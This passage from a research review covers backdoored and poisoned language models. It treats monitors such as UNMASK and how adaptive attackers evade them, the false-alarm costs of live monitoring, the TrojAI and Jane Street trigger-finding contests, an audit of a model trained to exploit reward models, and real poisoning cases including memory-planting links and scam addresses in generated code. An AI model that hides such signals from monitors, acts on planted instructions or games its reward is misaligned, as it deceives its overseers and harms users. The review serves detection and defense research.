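where c is the probability the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is hidden. The suspicion score is influence × independence. The word "Peru" has a strong influence on an answer about Peru, but the rest of the question often makes it more likely. A trigger has a strong influence and no natural connection to the words around it.

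UNMASK raises an alarm if any token scores above a threshold set on 50 clean prompts. In tests on 40 backdoored models, it detected an average of 99.3% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods. ConfGuard, adapted to these models, detected at most 7% of triggered prompts in any of the eight tests of one attack. When the researchers replanted four of the backdoors by retraining all of the model's weights, UNMASK's AUROC was at least 0.97. UNMASK also detected triggers that were common words, such as "please".

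Longer triggers were harder to detect, because hiding one word leaves the others in place. With a three-word trigger, the detection rate fell to 61% for one of four payloads but was at least 93% for the others.

An alarm also shows which token is suspicious, and UNMASK identified the right one more than 99% of the time on average. A defender can then train the model to give the same answer with or without that token. Training on 512 ordinary prompts this way reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%.

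Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who controls training and penalises the change in first predictions that UNMASK measures. The penalty removed the signal, but it also removed the backdoor. Attack success fell from 82% to 6% at the weakest penalty for which they report a success rate, and to 2% at the strongest.

This is encouraging, but it covers only one payload, one model and one way of hiding the signal. The payload was malicious code that the model inserted into its answers, so a penalty on changing the first predictions worked directly against it. The researchers' analysis includes a case where changing the prompt alters the answer as a whole without altering the first prediction at any single position, so influence may not always reveal a backdoor.

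Other signals have been easier to remove. Khilar's attacker hid the backdoor's trace from a scan of the weights and kept the backdoor working, and Liu and Zou's attacker hid the trace from explanations in the same way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that a penalty during training can also defeat detectors that compare activations. Its own detector does not use activation patterns and still separated the triggered inputs perfectly. Whether an attacker can hide a signal seems to depend on whether the backdoor needs that signal to work. Each monitor therefore needs its own tests against adaptive attackers, and one that still works under a single training penalty may fail against a different trigger or payload.

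### False alarms on live traffic

A false positive rate of 5% is common in these experiments. On a service with a million requests a day, that rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms daily, which would be unmanageable. The table is based on the assumptions that ten of those requests contain a trigger, that the monitor catches all ten, and that a person needs two minutes to review each alarm.

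| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Genuine alarms | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in about 5,000 | 1,667 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in about 100 | 33 hours |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, reviewing the flagged requests would take more than 200 people working eight hours a day. Blocking those requests automatically would avoid the work but annoy users. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. At a 0.1% rate, the chance would be about 2%.

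False alarms do less harm when the monitor's response is milder. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) describes a monitor for small text classifiers that finds the word with the most suspicious attention and gradients, changes one or two of its letters and lets the classifier continue. A misspelt word rarely changes the meaning of a clean text. However, the method assumes that the trigger is a short, rare word.

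Reaching a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes far more clean data than most of these tests used. UNMASK sets its threshold at the third-highest score among 50 clean prompts. If new clean prompts come from the same source, each has an average chance of 3 in 51, or 5.9%, of exceeding that threshold. This fits the 5.2% to 7.6% that the researchers measured on clean models. Because 50 is a small sample, the true rate for any one threshold could easily be as low as 1% or as high as 14%. Even a threshold set at the highest of the 50 scores would flag one clean prompt in 51 on average. Lowering that average to 0.1% requires about 1,000 clean prompts.

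Checking the result takes even more data. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets thresholds on one part of its data and measures false alarms on another, using 1,101 clean runs in all. This is careful compared with other work in this area, but even if none of the 1,101 runs raised an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.27%.

These calculations assume that tomorrow's traffic resembles the clean prompts used to set the threshold. In practice it changes when a new customer arrives, a product adds a feature or users start writing in another language. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of ordinary conversations but 60% of multiple-choice questions, like ConfGuard at its worst. If a company that sets exams signs up and supplies a fifth of the traffic, the overall rate becomes

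0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%,

and the daily alarms rise from 50,000 to 160,000 without any change in the model or any attack. Traffic can also change in the other direction, so that clean scores fall and the old threshold is higher than it needs to be. Nobody would notice, because the only symptom is fewer alarms.

Some monitors have thresholds that allow for changes in clean scores. *TMT* (2026), a monitor for robots, sets one of its thresholds at the 99th percentile of clean scores plus a margin based on how much those scores vary. A margin reduces false alarms but lets weaker signals through. Operators can also reset the threshold regularly using recent traffic, but that traffic may contain triggers. If they use 10,000 recent prompts and aim for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. An attacker who sent a few dozen triggered prompts while that traffic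 was being collected could raise the threshold above the scores that triggered prompts receive.

A monitor that uses little compute can instead pass suspicious requests to a slower, more accurate one. If the second monitor correctly dismissed 98% of 50,000 false alarms, 1,000 would remain. This works only if the two monitors tend to make different mistakes.

### Checking actions instead of text

The pretraining backdoor that runs a downloaded script causes harm only if the agent can reach the attacker's server and execute the file. A defender can block either step without detecting the trigger, so this approach is well suited to held-out triggers.

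Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises documents does not need to run commands, and one that edits code can work in an isolated copy of the project without passwords or an open internet connection. An allow-list goes further by naming the commands, addresses or recipients the agent may use and blocking everything else. For risky actions that an agent sometimes has to take, such as deleting files or making payments, the system can ask a person to confirm.

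These checks also raise false alarms, because they block legitimate actions that nobody thought to allow. But a blocked command is easier to judge than an unusual activation, and the rules do not change when users write about different subjects. Confirmation is the weakest of the three, because someone who has approved a hundred harmless commands may not read the next one carefully. The system should therefore require it only when the possible damage justifies the interruption.

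The payloads planted by Wang, Lin and colleagues show the limits of such checks. Two are instructions to the reader, one to forward every saved password to an outside address and the other to delete every file in a home directory. Limited access or an allow-list could stop an agent from carrying these out. Two others are false claims, that vaccines contain microchips and that the moon is made of cheese. The model can spread these just by writing an answer, which it is meant to do.

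Insecure code falls in between. Saving a file is a normal action for a programming agent, so an allow-list would normally permit it even if the contents had a subtle flaw. Separate security tests might find the flaw before anyone runs the program, and limiting the finished program's access could reduce the damage.

When Khilar's model wrongly agrees that the capital of Peru is Quito, it doesn't open a file, contact a server or spend money. A checker would need the correct answer for comparison to block that response. A backdoor that makes a model slightly harsher about one company is even harder to block, because there may be no single correct answer.

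## Blind tests: contests and audits in which the trigger was withheld

Khilar finalized a detection method in writing before inventing the triggers for its main test, but most other designers tested their detectors on backdoors they had planted themselves. Even careful designers can unintentionally fit a method to such backdoors. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector on 12 models, and no version does better than chance. A single version has a 7% chance of classifying at least nine of the 12 correctly, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent versions does so is 78%. If the team publishes only its best version, it will probably report at least 75% accuracy for a method that doesn't work.

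In a blind test, the organisers plant the backdoors and keep the answers secret, so the searchers cannot tune their method to them. This also puts the searchers closer to the position of a real defender. The result still depends on which backdoors the organisers plant and how much they tell the searchers.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran blind tests in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 rounds that covered image recognition, language, game-playing agents and malware detection.

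In each round, teams from universities and companies received models labelled as clean or poisoned and used them to develop a detector. They submitted the detector as a self-contained program, which the organisers ran on test models the teams had never seen. The best detectors also had to classify a separate holdout set. This was a useful precaution because teams could submit many times and might learn a little about the test set from each score.

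For an image round in February 2021, the organisers compared detectors' scores on the training models and on two hidden sets, test and holdout. Several detectors did better on the training models than on the hidden ones. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. Test scores were not clearly better than holdout scores, so the teams do not seem to have exploited the leaderboard. They had fitted their detectors too closely to the labelled training models, which a paper without hidden models might never have revealed.

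Detectors also worked less well on models from other rounds. Those that did well on image classifiers from December 2020 mostly did poorly on image classifiers from February 2021, although the task was the same. One team's detectors, however, worked on a wider range of models as the rounds went on.

Keeping the models secret did not stop teams from adapting to the scoring rule. Early rounds relied on cross-entropy, the average of

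−ln(probability that the detector gave to the correct answer),

where lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. Giving a clean model a 99.9% probability of being poisoned costs 6.9, but giving it 90% costs only 2.3, so teams had a reason to limit their detectors' confidence. In one round, a team submitted a detector that could answer only 0 or 0.92. It had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUROC of 0.958. Another submission from that round had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244 but separated clean from poisoned models better, with an AUROC of 0.992. The organisers later gave more weight to AUROC, which ignores how confident the answers are.

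### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Most TrojAI teams settled on one of two approaches. One, weight analysis, searches a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had many clean and poisoned examples to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect.

In trigger inversion, a form of trigger recovery, the detector searches for an input that produces a suspected payload, then checks how reliably it does so. This takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contest, especially as the models grew. The table shows the AUROC of three teams that used it on language tasks.

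| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Summary round, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

These figures come from a list of rounds in which trigger inversion worked acceptably, so they leave out most of its failures. Even so, two teams using the same general approach could get different results, such as 0.92 and 0.75 in January 2022. The approach also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It has difficulty when several triggers lead to the same payload, or when the trigger looks like normal data, for example when it is a topic.

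### From a perfect score to near chance

In the April 2024 round for large language models, Purdue's BAIT, which searches for a fixed payload, had an AUROC of 1.00. It scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round, on its first attempt and without tuning. This is the kind of evidence a blind test should provide, but it should be read with some care because there were only 12 models. If half of them were clean, a detector with a false positive rate of 39% would still have a one-in-20 chance of flagging none of the clean ones. The poisoned models also had fixed sentences as payloads, which suits BAIT, though it did less well on the fixed-sentence backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted.

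In October 2024, a new round used language models trained to follow instructions. Every detector had an AUROC below 0.6, which is close to guessing, and a cross-entropy above 1.0. Answering 50% every time would have given a better cross-entropy, so the detectors were often confidently wrong. A perfect score in April had been a poor predictor of how detectors would do six months later.

The choice of poisoned models had also made the April round easier. The organisers admitted a model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Attackers may settle for less, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University took four detectors that had scored 1.00 in the contest and ran them on 12 models that had failed this requirement. The detectors' scores now varied widely, and the worst did little better than chance.

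Weak backdoors did not always cause such a collapse. In an earlier round, small language models answered questions about a text, and the organisers accepted only models that scored at least 0.75 for how well the payload appeared. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the researchers ran every submitted detector on the rejected models, the median loss of AUROC was less than 0.05. The difference may come from the models, the payloads or the detectors, but 12 large models are too few to tell.

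A backdoor that does less damage to normal performance may be harder for detectors to find, as well as for quality tests. In August 2024, the teams examined 462 small models that recognise Windows malware. No detector met the usual standard for the organisers' analysis, so it covered the five that came closest. These detectors correctly identified 89% of poisoned models with a clean accuracy below about 86.5%, but only 82% of those above it. Some of that gap could be chance, but in two rounds with game-playing agents, detectors also did worse on the agents that performed better, classifying about 85% of them correctly, compared with about 94% of the others.

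In the malware round, the five detectors also raised many false alarms despite a moderate average AUROC of 0.72. Combining the analysts' figures, the detectors caught about 83% of the poisoned models but wrongly flagged about 72% of the clean ones. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks models, and a sensible ranking is of little use if the threshold for flagging a model is badly set.

### Triggers that nobody planted

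Some false alarms in TrojAI pointed to real weaknesses. An image classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, because most photographs of cows contain grass. Adding a patch of grass to another picture can then make the classifier more likely to label it "cow", much as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural Trojans". An attacker who discovers one can use it without poisoning anything.

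Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably causes a wrong answer, and a person who tries the input will see it work. That proves the model has a weakness but not that anyone tampered with it. The jailbreak strings that Hughes and colleagues found in language models are similar. A company that only wants safe software might reject the model whether or not someone tampered with it, but a company that has to decide whether a supplier is dishonest needs to know if someone did.

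TrojAI's organisers studied these natural triggers with statistical tests and deliberately placed image patches. Their list of unsolved problems still includes reliably distinguishing natural triggers from planted ones.

Even a planted trigger may not stand out in a language model. The organisers measured how much attention a poisoned Llama 2 model gave each word of a conversation. While the model wrote its harmful answer, the trigger received a lot of attention, but so did full stops and the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. These attract attention in clean models too, so someone searching for the most influential words would have to rule them out first. The organisers compared only one request with and without the trigger, so the result doesn't show how common this difficulty is.

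A recovered trigger may also be unrecognizable to the person who has to judge it. TrojAI researchers entered a method called FEUD in a 2024 contest on image classifiers. It reconstructed triggers as pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. For four triggers that were small patches added to a photograph, such as a smiley face or a clownfish, an average of 59% chose correctly. For four triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, the average was 12.5%, the same as guessing. The contestants knew the triggers but the people judging the pictures did not, so the figures measure how recognizable the pictures were to someone who didn't know the trigger.

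### Jane Street's contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a harder contest to the public, asking entrants to find the triggers for backdoors it had planted in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with about seven billion. Entrants did not know the payloads either, and they had no labelled examples to learn from.

They did have unusually good access. They could send prompts to the large models through an online service and read the internal activations, and they could download all the weights and compare them with the original public models. But few people can afford to run a model with 671 billion parameters, so not everyone could make full use of this access.

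According to tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the firm's post-contest update gave these results:

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
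| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to the number of living neighbours. Of about 100 entrants, roughly 15% found the warm-up trigger and roughly 3% fully solved the first large model.

The warm-up was easier partly because entrants could run it on their own machines and change its weights. Several of them took the difference between the suspect model and the original and exaggerated it:

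amplified weights = original + α × (suspect − original).

With α at about 5, the model began to write out the golden ratio without being asked. This revealed the payload and suggested that the trigger was mathematical too. The trigger was also broader than Jane Street intended. The model often responded to any mention of pi, so an ordinary mathematics test might have set it off by accident.

The trigger of the first large model was much narrower. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how an entrant found it after weeks of trying prompts and comparing activations had failed. On the last day of the contest, the entrant examined the weights. Only parts of the attention mechanism had changed, and the main direction of the change in several early layers matched tokens containing the letter O and a full stop. The entrant gave lists of these tokens to several chatbots, and Google's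 Gemini suggested that they might form a Game of Life board.

A few prompts confirmed it. Given a bare board, the first large model calculated the next state, while the second treated the board as a drawing. Adding the words "Solve this" before a board made the first model answer normally again. A benchmark that included the Game of Life would probably have introduced the puzzle in words, and so might have missed the backdoor.

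The same approach failed on the other two models. Their weight changes pointed to different tokens, including the marker for the assistant's turn, but the entrant could not work out a trigger from them. Comparing weights also requires the original model, which a company may never have published.

### How ordinary quirks passed for backdoors

In March 2026, before the results came out, Kruger claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026) to have found the triggers of all three large models. The evidence looked strong. Kruger used a test from *Sleeper Agents*, asking each model to say "I hate you" 100 times. The models normally refused, but each complied when given the right opening instruction.

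For the first model, that instruction gave the date as October 2025. Kruger tried six other months of 2025 and October in three other years, and the model kept refusing. The date also fit the contest's theme, since the original sleeper agents reacted to a year. Another entrant congratulated Kruger on solving the challenge.

All three answers were wrong. After Jane Street announced the winners on May 12, Kruger posted a correction further down the same page and left the original claim in place. The models had been following the instructions, as chat models often do. Jane Street's write-up mentions a similar mistake. Many entrants noticed that greeting a model as Claude made it respond as if it were Claude, which the firm called "a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors".

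The size of the search helps to explain the error. Kruger had recorded more than 5,000 tests. If only one irrelevant prompt in 1,000 happened to overcome a refusal, someone who tried 5,000 different prompts would expect to find about five. Repeating one of them would show that the effect was real, and rewording it might make the effect disappear, as if the trigger were precise, but neither result would show that anyone had planted it.

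An experiment by tushard illustrates the same point with a more worrying behaviour. The first large model wrote a login function that checked hashed passwords (scrambled versions that are safer to store). When a system instruction gave the current year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, the model compared plain passwords instead, but with 2026 it used hashed ones again. The year was not the trigger that Jane Street later disclosed, though the pattern looks almost exactly like a sleeper agent that writes insecure code in certain years. The instruction "Hello." had the same effect as the year 2025, and "bananas" had no effect.

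Comparing models exposed another false lead. A request for a poem about spring, wrapped in a particular format, made the second model answer as if it were a software tool. A request about autumn in the same format did not. The contrast held up when tushard repeated it, and the activations differed too. But the first model gave the same kind of answer to the spring request, and a trigger that Jane Street had planted only in the second model should not have worked there.

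Some entrants used stronger controls and still went wrong. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two friends rented enough computing power to amplify the large models and run a gradient-based search for triggers. They concluded that each backdoor made its model repeat a particular word or fragment, and they found strings that produced the repetition. The search failed when they swapped the payloads between models, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3. Both results suggested that the behaviour came from Jane Street's training.

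Their answer for the first model, the repeated fragment "ODE", does not match the Game of Life. The retraining may have caused the behaviour, as the controls suggested, but retraining changes many things besides the rule its designer wants to plant. Amplifying those changes can bring out side effects that never appear in normal use. The pair acknowledged that they had no principled way to tell a backdoor from a quirk or from something the amplification had created.

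The pair had also tried other published ideas on the contest models. A search for recurring strings, much like the second step of Microsoft's scanner, found nothing useful on the warm-up model. A linear probe like the one Anthropic built for its sleeper agents reacted about as strongly to harmless strange text as to real triggers. These were the pair's own adaptations, not full tests of the original methods, but they show that a method's results can change greatly on models other than those it was developed on.

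According to Kruger's correction, the analysis of the first model's weights had brought up many full stops and letter Os. Kruger dismissed them as noise because they are common in all text, and chose the more meaningful word "October" instead. The entrant who solved the model had seen much the same tokens but took them seriously.

Kruger now thinks that amplifying the weights would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously. That seems too optimistic, because zxsimon and a friend amplified the weights of all three large models and mostly saw encyclopaedia-like text in several languages. Jane Street listed German text from the third model among the false leads. A method that works very well on a seven-billion-parameter model may need a lot of luck, or a better choice of layers, on one nearly a hundred times larger.

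### Audits with and without the training data

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) describes an auditing game, in which a small number of teams investigate a model in depth. Anthropic's researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model came to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things that had never earned it a reward. Four teams then looked for concerning behaviour without knowing the model's objective or how the researchers had trained it.

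Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. Because only one team worked under that limit, we can't tell whether it failed because of limited access or because of differences in skill or luck. The result is consistent with the Jane Street contest, where some entrants made no progress until they examined the weights.

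Access to the training data is particularly valuable because someone who reads it may find a description of the strange behaviour. With only the model, they must first provoke that behaviour or find traces of it. Jane Street's entrants had no training data. Companies that fine-tune their own models have it, but those that download a finished model usually don't.

This audit was also easier in one respect than a search for a backdoor, because the hidden objective affected the model's answers to many kinds of request and a team could notice it while exploring. Similar exploration would reveal almost no sign of a backdoor that responds only to a bare Game of Life board.

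Audits can also go wrong by asking for a yes or no instead of a specific trigger, which a defender can test. An automated auditor tested in October 2026 almost always answered yes when asked whether a model had a hidden policy, even when the model was clean, so the answer was nearly useless. But the auditor named the right trigger in nine of ten runs, and it never did so on the clean model.

Nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Testing only one clean model is a bigger limitation, because repeated audits of it show how consistently the auditor treats that model but can't show how often the auditor would invent a convincing trigger for other clean models.

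### What the searchers knew

These tests differ so much in design that their success rates cannot be put on one scale. The table sets out the main differences.

| Test | Known about the payload | Access | Clean models to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, April 2024 | Labelled examples | Weights | Yes, among 12 models | AUROC up to 1.00 |
| TrojAI, October 2024 | Labelled examples | Weights | Yes | AUROC below 0.6 |
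| Jane Street, warm-up | Nothing | Weights, easy to run | No | About 15 of 100 entrants |
| Jane Street, large models | Nothing | Weights, costly to run; prompts and activations online | No | 3 entrants solved one of three |
| Anthropic's auditing game | Nothing | Weights and training data for three teams, prompts only for one | No | 3 of 4 teams |

Knowing the payload makes the trigger much easier to find. Until zxsimon and a friend saw the golden ratio in the warm-up model's output, they had no target for a search. A standard gradient-based search then soon produced short strings that set it off, nearly all of them containing the word "pi". Limited-parameter fine-tuning, which Kane and colleagues tested on models from the AuditBench collection, also starts from a suspected behaviour. A defender who has only a general worry about a model, like Jane Street's entrants, has no specific behaviour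 to search for.

Unlike a real defender, the entrants knew that every model had a backdoor. This ruled out false alarms on clean models, but it encouraged people to see meaning in every oddity. One entrant remembers being suspicious when a model replied to "banana" by repeating the word. If Jane Street had included a few retrained models without backdoors and told entrants that some models were clean, the number of "solutions" to those models would have measured how often such reasoning goes wrong.

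TrojAI did include clean models, so it could report an AUROC. But teams could learn from its labelled examples what sort of backdoor to expect. A stricter test would combine hidden payloads with many clean models that had been through similar retraining. A detector would have to examine 59 of these clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 5%.

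This would be expensive for the largest models. Jane Street apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours on its three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, or nearly 7,000 each. If a clean version took as long to train, 59 would take about 390,000 GPU-hours. Organisers can afford that many controls for models with a few billion parameters, but the October 2024 round and the two unsolved Jane Street models give little reason to assume that a result on one kind of model will hold for another.

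## Observations of deployed systems

Nobody has a list of which commercial AI systems are poisoned, whereas the organisers of a contest know which models they poisoned. The evidence about commercial systems is therefore of three kinds, from weakest to strongest: that poison could get into the data, that it did get in, and that a system misbehaved because of it.

### Ways in that researchers have measured

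Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that a stranger could have cheaply altered datasets that people were still downloading. Large image collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Buying enough domains to control 0.01% of a collection cost $60 a year or less.

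For "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical", researchers bought some expired domains that image datasets still linked to. They served no images from the domains and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's label for a targeted picture 60% of the time.

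Developers train models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in the data even if volunteers soon remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. The estimate leaves out obstacles such as limits on rapid editing.

Six of the image collections now publish cryptographic hashes, which reveal any change to a file. But websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. In one collection, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched the originals. Rejecting every mismatch would therefore discard 62% of the available images, even if nobody had poisoned any.

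Hashes also can't detect poison that is already on the page at the first crawl, as with the web comments that Graf and colleagues studied. At their estimated rate of 0.13% of crawled pages, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set.

This estimate counts every page with comments, but only about 23% of those pages let people comment without an account. If an attacker used only these, the share would fall to about 0.03%, less than Wikipedia's share of the Dolma 3 training set, and the number of pages to try would rise above 800,000. However, attackers can create accounts. A change to WordPress's default settings could make attacks harder on many sites at once, since 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress.

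### Poison found in real data

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain attack. For one collection they had the original images, so they could look for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one, which was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious, but they left most unchecked.

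By 2026, deliberately bad text had reached a public web archive. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. One, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Others, called tarpits, trap crawlers in endless pages of generated nonsense, mainly to waste their time.

The researchers collected web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, then looked them up in Common Crawl and read the archived pages. Six monthly crawls from the first half of 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from Poison Fountain and two tarpits, with only 14 coming from Poison Fountain.

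Most pages in the Common Crawl archive never reach a training set. A search of part of FineWeb, which is built from that archive, found one tarpit page among more than 443 million documents. One page of nonsense won't harm a model, but it reached the dataset without anyone having special access.

Quality filters did not detect the errors. Human reviewers found defects in 66.5% of the files in a sample of Poison Fountain's code, yet 93.6% of its code passed a standard filter, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Its prose had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a perplexity filter would have favoured it. Two of three text pipelines removed most of the prose, but they did so because it resembled technical documentation, and they removed even more of the genuine documentation.

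Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train any models on this material, so its effect is unknown. They could find it only because the tools' operators had announced what they were doing. Poison Fountain generates new output for each request, so even a search for copies of its known output would find little.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood AI training data rather than to attract readers. The misinformation tracker NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

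Another audit found much less disinformation. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the websites that spread it. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to gaps in the available information, not to successful manipulation. If few reliable pages cover a subject, a chatbot that searches the web may find the propaganda first, whether or not its training data contained any.

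### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. A company's website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary but also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The topic of a later question then acts as the trigger. For example, a question about investments could lead the assistant to mention the company.

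Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses rather than criminal groups, and some were in health or finance. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

The researchers found the links by inspecting web addresses in email traffic, not by noticing that an assistant's answers had got worse. The links show that companies attempted the manipulation, but not how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own Copilot.

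An assistant that does save a bad instruction may act on it. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) tested this on real products, ChatGPT and Gemini, instead of a laboratory agent. Researchers planted preferences for insecure programming in the assistants' memories. For 17 requests, ChatGPT wrote safe code without the planted memory and vulnerable code with it. Gemini did the same for 14 requests. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model's code varies from one attempt to the next.

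### A scam address in generated code

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case of harm. In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency. The first two versions were harmless, but when he specified a particular trading platform, ChatGPT wrote code that sent his wallet's private key to a scammer's server. He ran it and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes.

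The platform was legitimate but had no official interface for trading programs. Scammers exploited this by posting documentation for a fake one on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. The documentation may have been meant for human readers as much as for AI. The model most likely learned the address from those pages, but outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI has not published its training data.

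The result closely resembles a backdoor triggered by a topic. The victim discovered the problem when he lost his money. A programming benchmark would probably not have mentioned the platform, and a test that did might have checked only whether the code ran.

Chen and colleagues then deliberately searched for similar cases. They used language models to turn 28,570 pages from known scam sites into normal programming requests, then checked every web address in the code generated from those requests against services that track malicious sites. Across four models from 2024, 4.24% of the generated programs contained a malicious address. The rate for everyday programming is probably far lower, because every request was based on the subject of a known scam.

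The researchers also kept 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code, and tested them on seven models from 2025. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of the answers contained a malicious address. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose requests that had already caused failures, but they show that the problem was not limited to one developer or one generation of models.

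This audit looked for a payload that existing services could recognise, so nobody had to guess a secret phrase. It also found scam sites missing from the original lists, and a major database later confirmed and added 62 of them. The audit cannot prove that each address came from poisoned training data, because scammers choose names that sound official, and a model that invents a plausible address might occasionally match one of theirs.

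### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes behaviour that looks even more like a planted backdoor. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, 50 programming tasks. It paired each task with 121 versions of an opening instruction that said who the code was for, and ran each combination five times. A language model then scored the code for security.

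Without any added details, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail unrelated to the task. Unrelated references to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the difference of 8.2 points has a standard error of about 3.7 points. That would be fairly good evidence from a single planned comparison. But with 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two increases at least that large on average. Finding a similar effect for several related subjects is more persuasive.

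Scoring errors could also have affected the result. A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and a person who checked 85 of the answers found that it was right for 91% of them. If its mistakes were equally common for every subject, they would tend to hide a real difference. If it was more likely to wrongly call code vulnerable when Tibet was mentioned, its mistakes could create a false difference.

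In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports four attempts to reproduce the effect. Each compared politically sensitive instructions with a neutral one, and none showed a noticeable difference. The first copied CrowdStrike's approach with 20 tasks and five answers to each. The second used simpler yes-or-no questions about security flaws, and the third tested general programming ability. The last used 282 examples from an existing security test, which checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model.

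These failures do not refute CrowdStrike's result either. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, an experiment with 100 answers per instruction would have only about a 28% chance of finding a significant difference, and one with 282 would have only about a 64% chance. In the first attempt, the scoring model rated 85% of the code vulnerable even with the neutral instruction, which left little room for an increase. CrowdStrike did not publish every detail of its method, and gersonkroiz acknowledges having no background in security.

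The gap between 19% and 85% shows how much a baseline depends on the tasks and the scoring. In *CIPHER* (2026), a test of cryptographic programming, seven models wrote vulnerable code in response to 74.2% of neutral requests. Asking for secure code reduced this only to 71.7%. A vulnerability rate is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison on the same tasks.

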